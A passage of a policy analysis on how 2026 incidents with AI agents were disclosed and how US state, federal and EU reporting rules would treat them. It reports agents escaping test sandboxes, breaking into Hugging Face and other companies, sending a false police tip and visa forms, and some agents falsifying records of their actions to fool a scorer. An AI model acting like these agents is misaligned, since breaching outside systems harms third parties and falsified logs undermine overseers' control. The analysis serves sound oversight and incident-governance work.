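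The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 83 days, so a rule requiring companies to report within a set time of discovering an incident would have affected only the last eleven. To detect the incident sooner, Anthropic would have had to monitor its models' actions more closely as they happened. Hoefer similarly observes that the episode involves at least three separate clocks.

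The nine days are harder to excuse than the 72, because in July Anthropic contacted the companies only three days after finding the break-ins. It may have felt less urgency about a tip that did no damage, or it may have wanted to finish collecting the October cases before telling anyone. But the harm was small only because the police department's system happened to mark the tip as spam, so homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic could hardly have known that before it called.

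Only Anthropic was likely to discover this event. The police did not know that a machine had written to them, and the two companies that Anthropic reached in July did not know that a model had been in their systems either. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its intruder and published within days. When an incident leaves little trace with the victim, the developer's willingness to search its own records matters more than how quickly it reports.

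### Does one company's disclosure draw out others?

After one company came forward, its rivals did too. This would be expected if disclosure encourages disclosure, but the immediate reasons were quite different.

| Made public (2026) | Developer | What came out | Immediate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three break-ins | A review that Anthropic began because of OpenAI's announcement |
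| 4 August | Anthropic | Unsanctioned actions in a British test | The government tester's own report |
| 5 August | Meta | One break-in | A report in The Information |
| 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth break-in | The collection of records for METR |
| 18 September | Google | Three break-ins | A report in *The Wall Street Journal* |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Visa forms, the police tip and other actions | Cases that Anthropic found in late September |

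The link between OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's is the best supported. Anthropic wrote that it began its review in response to the OpenAI incident, praised OpenAI for publishing, and urged other laboratories to search their own records. The review started within two days and found break-ins that were up to three months old. Without OpenAI's announcement, the break-ins might have gone unnoticed for much longer, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection.

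The companies' statements about slowing down are a weaker parallel. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed a temporary pause in some training and testing after OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. Anthropic was also arguing for a slower pace across the industry at the time, so it had a reason to mention the pause regardless of what OpenAI had done.

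Meta and Google fit the pattern poorly. Both spoke after journalists had the story. Google's case came out 50 days after Anthropic had called on other laboratories to check, even though Google had used the same test supplier. Google may already have known about the case in early August, in which case its rivals' example was not enough to make it publish. Otherwise, either the example did not make it search thoroughly or the search was slow.

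Another possible explanation for the cluster is that the companies shared a supplier. Willison (2026) quotes the *Journal*'s report that Irregular was also involved in incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular opened its own investigation. It could then have warned its other clients, and people at any of these companies could have talked to reporters. In that case, several incidents would have surfaced within weeks even if no developer had felt pressure from a rival's candour. OpenAI would still have had some influence, because its announcement prompted the review through which Irregular learned of the problem.

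Anthropic's and Google's break-ins dated from January, April and May but became public only in late July and afterwards, so a sudden rise in accidents cannot explain the cluster of disclosures, at least in these cases. Companies started looking harder for incidents, or they and their employees became more willing to talk about them.

Publicity may also have been a motive, since an account of a model's hacking skill advertises the model. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mockingly paraphrased Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." This motive is more plausible for the July post, which compared Anthropic's incidents favourably with OpenAI's, than for the September one, in which Anthropic withdrew its more flattering explanation. The October report came shortly before the company filed to sell shares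 to the public, which would have given it a separate reason to disclose known problems.

One company's disclosure can show a rival where to look for incidents, and this happened at least once. The dates are much weaker evidence that disclosure makes a rival more willing to publish what it finds. The record covers only a few American companies over three months, and only the incidents that became public. Outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that searched and found nothing from one that never searched or one that hid what it found.

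### The cost of candour

Hoefer warns that a detailed report on what failed, and on what staff knew at the time, could be as valuable to "a plaintiff, regulator, or prosecutor" as to engineers trying to prevent the next incident. Companies that publish such reports may therefore attract more scrutiny than companies that say nothing, which may discourage their rivals from disclosing.

Recent actions by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, lend some support to this worry. In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios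 reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

The two companies that received these subpoenas had also published the most about their incidents. This is only weak evidence that disclosure prompted the subpoenas, because the two companies also had some of the most serious incidents to report and are among the most prominent developers. The FTC began its inquiry in the summer, so Anthropic's October report cannot have caused it, although the July disclosures might have. The agency also said it had sent demands for testimony to people at other AI companies.

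The White House task force on advanced AI responded to Anthropic's October report by describing the models' use of government systems as "unauthorized and fraudulent" and declaring that notifying the government of incidents was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the task force. A company that reports an incident to the task force is therefore telling a body partly led by the head of an agency that is investigating it. Even if Ferguson keeps the two roles separate, the company's lawyers will probably take this into account when they decide how much to write down.

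Silence also harms a company if the incident is later exposed. Meta's brief confirmation did not satisfy Congress. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" in a letter that asked for federal disclosure obligations. Google had to answer for both the break-ins and its delay in disclosing them. OpenAI has fared worst, since California has accused it in a lawsuit of concealing incidents as well as causing them. Defenders of openness can argue from these cases that a company does better to disclose an incident itself, early, than to have a newspaper or prosecutor reveal it.

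The argument depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company *D*, that exposure after silence costs *S*, and that the probability of exposure is *q*. A company that cares only about its own costs will then stay silent when

*q* × *S* < *D*

If exposure would harm a developer three times as much as disclosure, for example, it can expect less harm from silence as long as the probability of exposure is below one-third. The probability may well be higher for a large intrusion that involves an outside supplier, many employees and an angry victim, as Meta and Google discovered, but it is close to zero for a tip in a spam folder.

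A self-interested company therefore has the most reason to withhold minor incidents and near misses, and Anthropic's October report went against that incentive. A safe harbour, which is a legal promise to limit the use of a good-faith report against the company that made it, would reduce *D*. Penalties for concealment would raise *S*, but they would do little about events that nobody outside the company could notice.

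## Reporting laws in three US states and the European Union

A reporting law requires developers to disclose only the events that fit its definition, and usually only to officials. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law for frontier developers, and the European Union's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. The states' definition is so narrow that it probably did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, though the European rules probably did.

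### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or begins to. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds), or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
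2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

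The second and fourth forms depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

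A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause, identify the victims or describe any repairs. It may amend the report when it learns more, but does not have to.

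Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Competitors and foreign governments are not among the listed recipients. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. These reports may have to be vague to keep the companies anonymous, because so few companies train frontier models.

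Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the act for ignoring it. For a company the size of OpenAI, the fine adds little to the damage it would suffer if someone revealed that it had concealed an incident.

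Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the state to a danger before it causes a reportable incident, but developers make the assessments themselves, and these too are confidential.

The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, changes made to address opponents' concerns removed mandatory independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and narrowed several definitions. The law's whistleblower chapter counts the theft or alteration of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property damage, while the reporting chapter requires death or injury.

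### New York, Illinois and the work of putting the laws into practice

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same main elements in all three state laws: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. An earlier version of RAISE instead tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

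The New York law differs more on timing. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to the state. A company that operates in both states will therefore have to meet the shorter deadline. All three states use the same definition of an incident, however, so a shorter deadline does not make developers report events outside that definition.

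In California, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers and the public can submit reports. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the office's homeland security division, told state legislators that his staff had briefed developers on their obligations after the summer's break-ins, had scheduled more meetings and were writing procedures for responding to reports, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Asked whether the portal had received any reports, Snow did not give a number. The first annual summary, due from January, should include that figure.

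Some basic choices about carrying out SB 53 were still open in November, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026). They included how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. As the report describes the law, companies are trusted to manage risks and disclose evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Incidents are harder to verify than published frameworks because the developer first decides whether an event qualifies, and if it decides against reporting, Cal OES may have nothing to verify.

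### The AI Act's two duties

The European Union regulates AI models separately from the products built with them. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, can perform many different tasks. A high-risk system is an AI product for a sensitive use, such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid.

Article 55 of the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened.

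Both duties use the same definition of a serious incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full. An AI system must have malfunctioned, or been involved in an incident, in a way that directly or indirectly led to one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
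- serious harm to property or the environment.

Like most of California's definition, this one requires actual harm and so excludes near misses, but the harm can be far smaller. Property damage well below a billion dollars or one person's serious illness can be enough.

Article 73 sets reporting deadlines in days, while Article 55 requires only that providers report without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, sets deadlines in days for Article 55 reports. Companies may sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

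| Type of harm | General-purpose models, under the Code | High-risk systems, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

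Under the Code, the deadline for the first report runs from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. That report can be incomplete. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it should have described the chain of events, the harm, its response and the root cause, along with any related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses. A near miss does not require its own report, but the AI Office can learn of one through a report on a serious incident.

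The largest practical difference from California's SB 53 is that the Code requires signatories to file these follow-up reports, while SB 53 only permits them. A developer's first account of an incident is often wrong about the cause, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's both were in July, and the Code requires the developer to provide a better explanation later.

The duty on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act, delays the main requirements for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, so Article 73 will apply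 to few systems before then.

### The Hugging Face break-in under California's definition

The break-in clearly did not fit three of California's four categories. It did not kill or injure anyone, so it was not a reportable theft of weights or a reportable loss of control, regardless of how far OpenAI had lost control of its agents. It also did not do damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

The fourth category does not require an injury, but an event must meet several conditions at once. Arnold and Llerena examined these conditions in July and found each one uncertain.

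The first question was whether the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information, which could count as deception. But they might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and at first nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research later found that some agents had tried to falsify records of their actions, though apparently only to fool the automated scorer. The outcome may now depend on whether such a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The scorer is OpenAI's own software and checks the agents' work, so it could reasonably count, but a court could also decide that scoring a test is different from supervising a model.

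The next condition in California's law is that the deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception itself. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the exclusion arguably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

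Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, that the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Better hacking ability raises the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI models.

The statute's wording also offers some support for the opposing argument. Two of the three kinds of conduct in its definition of catastrophic risk are a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. The agents, a group of about 700, did both. An official could have argued that the same behaviour against a hospital network or a water system would threaten many lives, and that the break-in had made this risk much easier to foresee.

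California's officials disagreed. Snow told the August hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", but he did not go through the clauses. He added that the public had learned of the summer's break-ins through voluntary disclosure, not legal obligation. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so he may not have known about the attempts to falsify records. In September, a spokesperson for his office told the news site Mission Local that the law was not meant to make companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

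If the law had applied, it would have added almost nothing. OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August. It publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, in more detail than the state's form requires. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

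A broader definition would have mattered more for events that OpenAI did not publish, including most of the 80 or more losses of control cited in California's lawsuit. Officials could have seen the pattern earlier if OpenAI had recognised the incidents at the time and been required to report each one, even those that caused no injury.

KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no similar public disclosure rule for developers whose models do the hacking.

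### The same event under European law

The relevant duty for the break-in is the one on general-purpose models. Article 73 does not apply, because OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test and were not part of a high-risk product on the European market.

The AI Act may not cover every model involved in the attack. It exempts research and testing on a model before the provider places it on the market, and most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased prototype. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, and its part in the attack makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the whole event was outside the Act.

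The Act's four types of harm give a mixed answer:

- **Death or serious harm to health:** none occurred.
- **Critical infrastructure:** Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but the intrusion did not seriously and irreversibly disrupt anything like a power or transport network.
- **Fundamental rights:** EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so this clause could apply if the agents reached personal data. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the California hearing that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.
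- **Property:** Hugging Face had to investigate, repair its systems and replace credentials. Whether that amounts to "serious" harm to property is debatable.

The Code fits much better because its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the Code. If the deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July and an update about four weeks later. OpenAI shut down the last known copy of the model on 29 July. If that resolved the incident, the final report was due by 27 September.

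According to GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, OpenAI did notify the EU's authorities of the break-in, which California's officials did not think it had to report. European law may not have required the notice, since a company may report a doubtful case as a precaution. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to publish what it receives, so the public cannot compare OpenAI's notice with its later reports. The break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules.

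Lindsay testified that OpenAI had also begun sharing lessons about safe testing with the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement. These contacts were useful, but OpenAI could choose what to share.

Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out in 2025. The AI Act still applies to Meta's most capable models, but the Act's definition of a serious incident has no category for cybersecurity. Without the Code's five-day rule, a company in Meta's position could argue that it does not have to report a break-in with no clear damage to people, rights or property.

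### Should a reporting duty wait for harm?

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the American laws is that three of the four categories apply only after someone has been hurt or enormous damage has occurred, when officials and the public would usually know about it anyway. The fourth category, deception, requires a developer to understand an event quite well before deciding whether it qualifies, even though a report is supposed to help produce that understanding.

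Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty on what people outside the company could learn from an event. Developers would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that exposed a safety or security failure. They would report loss of control and theft of a model even if no harm resulted. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice, a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem, and periodic reports for less urgent events. They would also give agencies the power to adjust the rules and to investigate.

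The policy analyst Adam Thierer objects that broad reporting duties produce useless paperwork. This is a real danger, especially if the duty covers anything "unexpected", because models constantly do unexpected things. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts in its own review. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitoring already generates large numbers of alerts that people must check. They add that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki, which could mean one report or thousands. If Cal OES received thousands of minor reports, its staff might miss a serious one.

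The objection is less convincing when the law specifies which incidents to report. Suppose developers had to report every case in which a model entered an outside system without permission, whether or not it did damage. Anthropic, Meta and Google would together have reported fewer than a dozen known break-ins in 2026, and an employee could have completed the short Californian form in minutes. Even OpenAI's 80 losses of control would have been manageable to report. The main expense is detecting and investigating these events, which a responsible developer ought to do anyway.

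Timing also affects how burdensome reporting is. Fifteen days is a short time to establish why a model misbehaved, as the corrections to the July accounts showed, but it is plenty of time to report that something happened. The Code's combination of an early notice and later updates therefore works better than a single rushed report or a long one demanded at the outset.

The AI Act is better than SB 53 in setting a lower threshold for harm, but the two laws share several gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues that identifies three. Neither law requires developers to report near misses, counts related incidents together when each is below the threshold, or lets officials treat a case as more urgent because the harm could be irreversible. Anthropic's 20 mistaken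 visa applications illustrate the second gap, since each was trivial on its own.

California's SB 53 also does not require developers to report incidents with models below its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, though it encourages them to. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that one of the models in her company's disclosed incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold should be lowered.

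SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, might have covered the Hugging Face incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that it would have. The bill listed a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a type of safety incident, and it did not require deception. But the event also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, which is close to the condition that Arnold and Llerena found hardest to satisfy in SB 53.

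Political support for a wider duty grew after the summer. In August, OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had worked "to defeat security protocols" as one reason for recent legislation, although the best-known case had fallen outside the state's reporting duty. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the recommendations that followed, including expanded incident reporting and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. Legislators would have to adopt them, and the announcement does not specify which additional incidents developers would report.

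### Passing a report to another country

A report to one government helps a rival state only if the first government can pass it on. Article 78 of the AI Act requires European authorities to protect confidential information, including trade secrets, but its fifth paragraph allows an exception. The Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU, under three conditions:

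- the exchange is necessary;
- it is consistent with the relevant international and trade agreements;
- the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

Arnold and Llerena see this as an opportunity for the United States. The AI Office will receive reports about American models that no American law requires, and it could share the parts that bear on public safety or cybersecurity. They think the cost would be modest once officials have set up the system. However, the article only permits the Commission to share, and no other government can require it to. The United States would first need to negotiate the confidentiality arrangement and choose a regulator to receive the information.

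Article 78(5) does not restrict such arrangements to allies, so the Commission could legally conclude one with a Chinese regulator. The AI Act applies to any company that places a sufficiently capable model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The AI Office could therefore hold incident reports from both American and Chinese developers, and the Commission could offer each government reports that it cannot demand from the other country's companies. Article 78(5) comes closer than any other provision in these laws to a legal basis for disclosure between rival states.

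Europe would have strong reasons to be careful about sharing reports with other governments. Developers would probably write less in their reports if they expected a foreign government to read them, particularly one that supports their competitors. A report on how a model escaped can also describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. The Commission could share a general warning with many countries and give the details to only a few, but it would have to judge what each recipient might do with them.

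Reports are less certain to pass from California to European authorities. SB 53 names the bodies to which California may send a report, and all of them are domestic. California could send a report to the federal government, which might then share it with Europe, but SB 53 does not require either step.

### How rare these duties are elsewhere

Most countries have no frontier AI developer and must deal with models built abroad. Schwab and colleagues examined the laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft legislation of twenty such "middle powers", counting the EU as one, as of 30 July 2026. They recorded each provision on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

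Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects. Eleven had at least one provision on every subject, and five had more than one on each. Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI.

Where a duty to report incidents exists, it usually comes from an older system of regulation and applies to the organisations that use or sell AI products. For example, a bank might have to tell its financial regulator that an AI tool had failed, while the company that trained the underlying model would not have to report anything. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the study can act on what they find. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

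Schwab and colleagues' paper is a working draft, and a count of provisions does not measure how well officials enforce them. A country with one strong law could protect its citizens better than a country with ten pieces of guidance. The study also leaves out the United States and China because they host frontier developers. China has its own reporting rules.

If an American or Chinese model caused an incident in most of these countries, the government would therefore depend on the developer's goodwill, the press or a warning from another state. Kenya and Nigeria are trying to change this by drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers in the sample, although each would have to enforce them against companies headquartered on another continent.

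## From a company's own account to an independent investigation

An incident report records what a developer believes happened, while an investigation checks that belief against evidence and looks for causes. Their conclusions can differ considerably. METR and Redwood Research corrected OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motive, but only because OpenAI had invited them to investigate. California's reporting law does not require anyone to establish a cause, and Europe's Code of Practice leaves that to the developer.

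Two documents from autumn 2026 deal with this weakness. US agencies advised developers on how to investigate their own incidents, and the research organisation GovAI argued that the law should require independent investigators for serious cases.

### Control incidents in the federal guidance

NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency that also defends military networks, and CISA works on civilian cybersecurity. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It uses the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI, "super intelligence" or SI.

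The document's ten voluntary practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments in which developers test models.

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The event counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company. The operator's limits can be implicit. When Anthropic's model gave the Philadelphia police a false tip, Anthropic had not told it to avoid sending forms, but a developer following the guidance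 could hardly omit the event for that reason.

A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Because a control incident need not harm anyone, a near miss can be two steps away from harm. In May, OpenAI's agents were using an improvised message board when they should have been working in isolation. That was probably a control incident, and it happened about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. As of October 2026, developers in the United States could choose whether to report events in this broad category, while California's law required reporting only for a much narrower one.

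The meaning of "significant" is open to dispute. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as a subject that needs more work. Until developers share a scale, two of them could classify the same event differently, and a rival would learn little from comparing the totals in their records.

The NSA added to the confusion four days later with a press release that described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). The guidance requires no outside impact and refers to the operator's limits, which may differ from what a user wants. A developer that contained an escape inside its own network could cite the press release as a reason not to count the escape as a control incident, although the guidance is the more authoritative text.

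### Why an attack by an outsider does not count

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor a hostile outsider directed it. When an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them (prompt injection), NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the attack is not the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies when someone has planted a hidden trigger in the model.

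The agencies base this on a distinction between an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, and a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble. An agent that breaks into another company without instructions causes both. An agent that makes a payment or moves a machine without authorisation causes a control incident that may involve no hacking.

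The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A developer needs better defences against hostile text to prevent prompt injection. If an agent crosses a boundary unprompted, the developer needs to examine its training, its instructions and the barriers around it. The distinction also matters between states, because a government that sees an intrusion from abroad will want to know whether anyone ordered it.

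But investigators often have to work out the cause before they can apply the definition. The evidence on Hugging Face's servers could not show who, if anyone, had ordered the attack, and only OpenAI's records settled the question. To keep an event out of the statistics, a developer could also blame an outsider's manipulation, and only someone with access to its records could contradict the claim.

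### From preserved evidence to restart

Hoefer notes that the agencies want "much more than an email to Washington". An organisation that follows their advice would take these steps:

1. It preserves the evidence, before anyone wipes or rebuilds the affected machines.
2. It reconstructs what the agents did, and in what order.
3. It keeps logs that resist tampering. Some of OpenAI's agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, so an investigator cannot assume that ordinary logs are honest.
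4. It carries out a root-cause analysis, which looks beyond the immediate failure, such as an open internet connection, to the reasons for it.
5. It writes an after-action report on the event and the response.
6. It strengthens its controls before letting the agents resume work.

OpenAI's hacking tests show why the last step matters. The tests resumed in early July after a repair to one service, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Johnson reports that the guidance also calls for senior executives to be more personally involved, after learning of the risks, in deciding whether to pause or restart a project.

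Some of the preparatory advice would also make investigation easier. The agencies want developers to give outsiders a way to report incidents. The owner of an obscure German wiki would have needed one to complain about 17,000 unexplained posts. The agencies also recommend limiting agents' internet access to an approved list where possible, and using a monitored gateway for any access the agents need. This would reduce escapes and leave a record of attempts.

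The guidance also encourages partnerships with independent auditors, though it leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. Critics cited by Johnson complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two developers do not use established incident-response firms. Such firms know how to trace an intruder through a network but have less experience working out why a model behaved as it did. The Hugging Face inquiry would have benefited from both kinds of expertise, because METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the damage.

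The volume of data is also a problem. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people cannot read all the data. METR had the same problem in its own inquiry. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone, so human investigators will probably have to keep using AI for this work and check samples of its output by hand.

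The technical standards for such investigations are unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, describes the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. Its list of future work includes collecting evidence, sharing incident information, and dividing responsibilities among those who develop, deploy and use a model.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

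The White House had already asked for stronger measures. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's report of 9 October by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer writes that at its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. The voluntary guidance appeared the day after the meeting.

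The task force's demand covers more than the guidance does. According to Hoefer, the demand includes breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", in which a user gets around a model's safeguards, while the guidance concentrates on agents that cross a boundary by themselves. But when Hoefer wrote on 3 November, the government was still setting up the reporting system, and it was unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored the demand.

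Michael's process will have to define "immediately". A deadline that starts at discovery would not speed up detection, and slow detection caused most of the delay in the Philadelphia case. The process should also require later updates, as the European Code does, so that officials aren't left with only first guesses.

The choice of a defence official may affect how widely the information is shared. The Department of War has good reasons to keep details of new hacking methods secret, and a secret report would not help a foreign developer whose systems have the same weakness. NIST would be a more natural source of public lessons, and the guidance already provides for developers to share with it information on incidents and near misses.

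### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a GovAI policy brief dated 18 September, Zaheed Kara starts by noting that several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, yet the public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and developers that chose to disclose them. Kara makes seven recommendations, each addressing a failure that the 2026 cases illustrate.

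| Recommendation | Failure it would address |
|---|---|
| Extend compulsory reporting to near misses | American and European laws mostly wait for harm, so developers can keep early warnings to themselves |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, which European law may not cover |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR needed an invitation, and agreed with OpenAI on which questions to examine |
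| Make it possible to trace agents more reliably | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in, and the Philadelphia police did not know that a model had written to them |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators depend on records that a developer might delete or that agents might alter |
| Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports | A frank account can become evidence against the company that wrote it |
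| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and spread the lessons | European law does not oblige developers to share what they learn routinely with the rest of the industry |

The October guidance covers much of this, including near misses, internal testing, evidence and repairs, but it is voluntary. That is the main difference, and it matters most for the investigation, because a developer that chooses its investigators can also set the questions, stop the work when convenient and decline to invite them again.

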